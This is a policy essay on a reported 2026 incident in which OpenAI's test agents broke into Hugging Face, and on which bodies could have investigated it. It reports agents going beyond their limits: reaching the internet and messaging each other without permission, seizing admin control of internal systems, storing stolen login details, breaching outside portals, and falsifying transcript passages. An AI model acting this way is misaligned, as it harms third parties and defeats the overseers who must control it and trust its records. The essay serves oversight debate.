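Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff back to the hacking test. A day later they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they informed Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced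 the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 26 May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal system. Staff took the system offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later. Axios concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

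The trigger for a reporting duty determines how early outsiders hear about an incident. If OpenAI had been obliged to report a serious loss of control over its agents, outsiders could have heard about the problem on 5 July, six days before the break-in. If the duty had applied only to known harm to others, they would have heard on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI warned the maker of the compromised software about a flaw on 6 July because the software industry has a well-established custom of reporting flaws. The industry has no equally settled custom for reporting what AI agents do.

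### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack, with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

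The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and the contents of the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, which they estimate covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

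OpenAI still controlled the investigation in several ways:

- It set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the episodes in May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July.
- The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.
- The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves.
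- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some details of the research model's training and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers cannot verify this, but METR described the other restrictions openly, so it had little reason to protect OpenAI by hiding more.

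Even with legal powers, a government inspector would have had trouble reading and trusting the transcripts. They were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

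METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

METR wants future investigations to go further and trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this could take weeks or months and would need deep access. A commenter on a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The commenter also wanted a law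 to require this if companies refused.

### What the founding texts allowed

No international body had ever tried to investigate an incident like this, so each body's powers have to be inferred from its mandate. In most cases, the mandate makes clear whether the body could investigate.

The UN scientific panel may only assess existing research, and the International AI Safety Report is also written without any right to demand records. Government testing institutes examine OpenAI's models only with the company's agreement. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions the affected companies, its lawyers and its advisers, but no government agency. OpenAI may have informed one without saying so.

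The Council of Europe's AI convention was not yet in force in July, and the United States has not ratified it. Even in force, it might not have covered the attack, because it generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, such as the model behind most of the attack. It could arguably have applied anyway, because GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and testing that exposes private data can interfere with human rights. But it would then only have required a government to act and eventually report to a conference.

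The World AI Cooperation Organization was even further from having a role, since governments signed its founding agreement only on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The EU's AI Office may be an exception. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the office. It is uncertain whether this attack qualified, because the law defines serious incidents by harms such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and the research model was never on the market. The office's powers to demand documents and order corrective measures were not due to begin until 2 August.

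Article 34 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to investigate any situation that could lead to international friction. A break-in at one company would have been a weak case for an inquiry, let alone for binding measures, and the United States could have vetoed either.

| Power | Who used it after the attack | International right in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive notice | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Possibly the EU's AI Office |
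| Obtain records | METR and Redwood, with OpenAI's consent | None, unless the Security Council ordered it |
| Question staff | METR and Redwood, with OpenAI's consent | None, unless the Security Council ordered it |
| Order a halt | OpenAI, which stopped the test on 20 July and all work on the research model by 25 July | None, unless the Security Council ordered it |

### The Security Council and the White House accord

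On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council is the one UN body that could have ordered an inquiry into OpenAI, but a briefing places no duty on anyone.

Six days later President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

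Amodei had proposed closer oversight on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI developers. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Evaluators embedded at OpenAI in June might have questioned the decision to let the hacking test continue. METR's team arrived a month after that decision. But the embedded evaluators' access would still depend on a company's pledge, which the company could narrow or withdraw unless a law prevented it.

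### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States proposed an AI alert system to China on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the system at their summit in Washington five days later. They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

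The US and Chinese governments described nearly the same agreement in different terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In the American text, the government refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises another exchange by November. In the Chinese text, the government refers to an AI dialogue and promises an exchange in November. Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

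In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. The Hugging Face attack would fit that description. But Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on severe physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably fall below that level.

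The channel could not have given an early warning in July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so the American government could not have learned the cause from the company before then. China would have received an alert perhaps a day before OpenAI told the public.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat larger plans, in which he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

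Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even a general understanding is notable because the UN panel, the Council of Europe's convention and WAICO all leave out military AI. Bessent's account mentions no way to check compliance. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It says Xi asked for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

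Neither the United States nor China is asking for international inspectors. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. He was more open to working with China alone, and said the next day that the two countries could develop safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). China favours broader international cooperation, but through WAICO rather than an inspectorate.

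Rivalry between the US and China also limits what the dialogue can do. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

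### Would inspectors have helped?

Critics of an inspectorate can point to how quickly the companies acted. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within three days of it ending, and OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after finding the connection. By 26 August the public had a report from OpenAI and another from METR and Redwood, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists at 37 and 91 pages respectively. An AI agency that depended on government votes could be as slow as the IAEA's Board was in referring Iran to the Security Council.

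OpenAI's disclosure was not fully voluntary, however. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and found traces of OpenAI's server, so OpenAI would have had trouble staying silent for long. The May and June episodes had no comparable public victim, and OpenAI described them in detail only after the larger attack. When someone else is about to identify a company, its openness is weaker evidence that voluntary disclosure is adequate.

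A better argument for an inspectorate is that it could pursue the questions METR was not allowed to. Other developers need to know whether ordinary training methods produced this behaviour, and whether OpenAI's fixes work. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. An inspector who could examine several companies might find a common cause that none of them could find alone.

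But many of the agencies proposed so far would have missed the escape, because they would monitor chips and large training runs, and these agents escaped during a test of models that OpenAI had already trained. An official counting chips would have seen computers doing approved work. The strictest proposals would have prevented the attack by banning models of this size, a much larger step than investigating what went wrong.

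The incident is a stronger argument for accident investigators than for an agency like the IAEA. In aviation, under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the country where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident holds an inquiry, and the country where the aircraft is registered may send observers. A similar rule for AI could let an affected country open an inquiry and could require the developer's government to obtain the company's records. It would not need permanent inspectors in data centres or an agreement on how much computing power is dangerous.

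Such a rule would have changed little for Hugging Face, because the attack came from an American developer and an American agency could already have led any inquiry. It would matter more for Australia, which says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Australian officials can examine their own portal, but OpenAI has the records of what the agent did, so they need either the company's cooperation or legal help from the United States.
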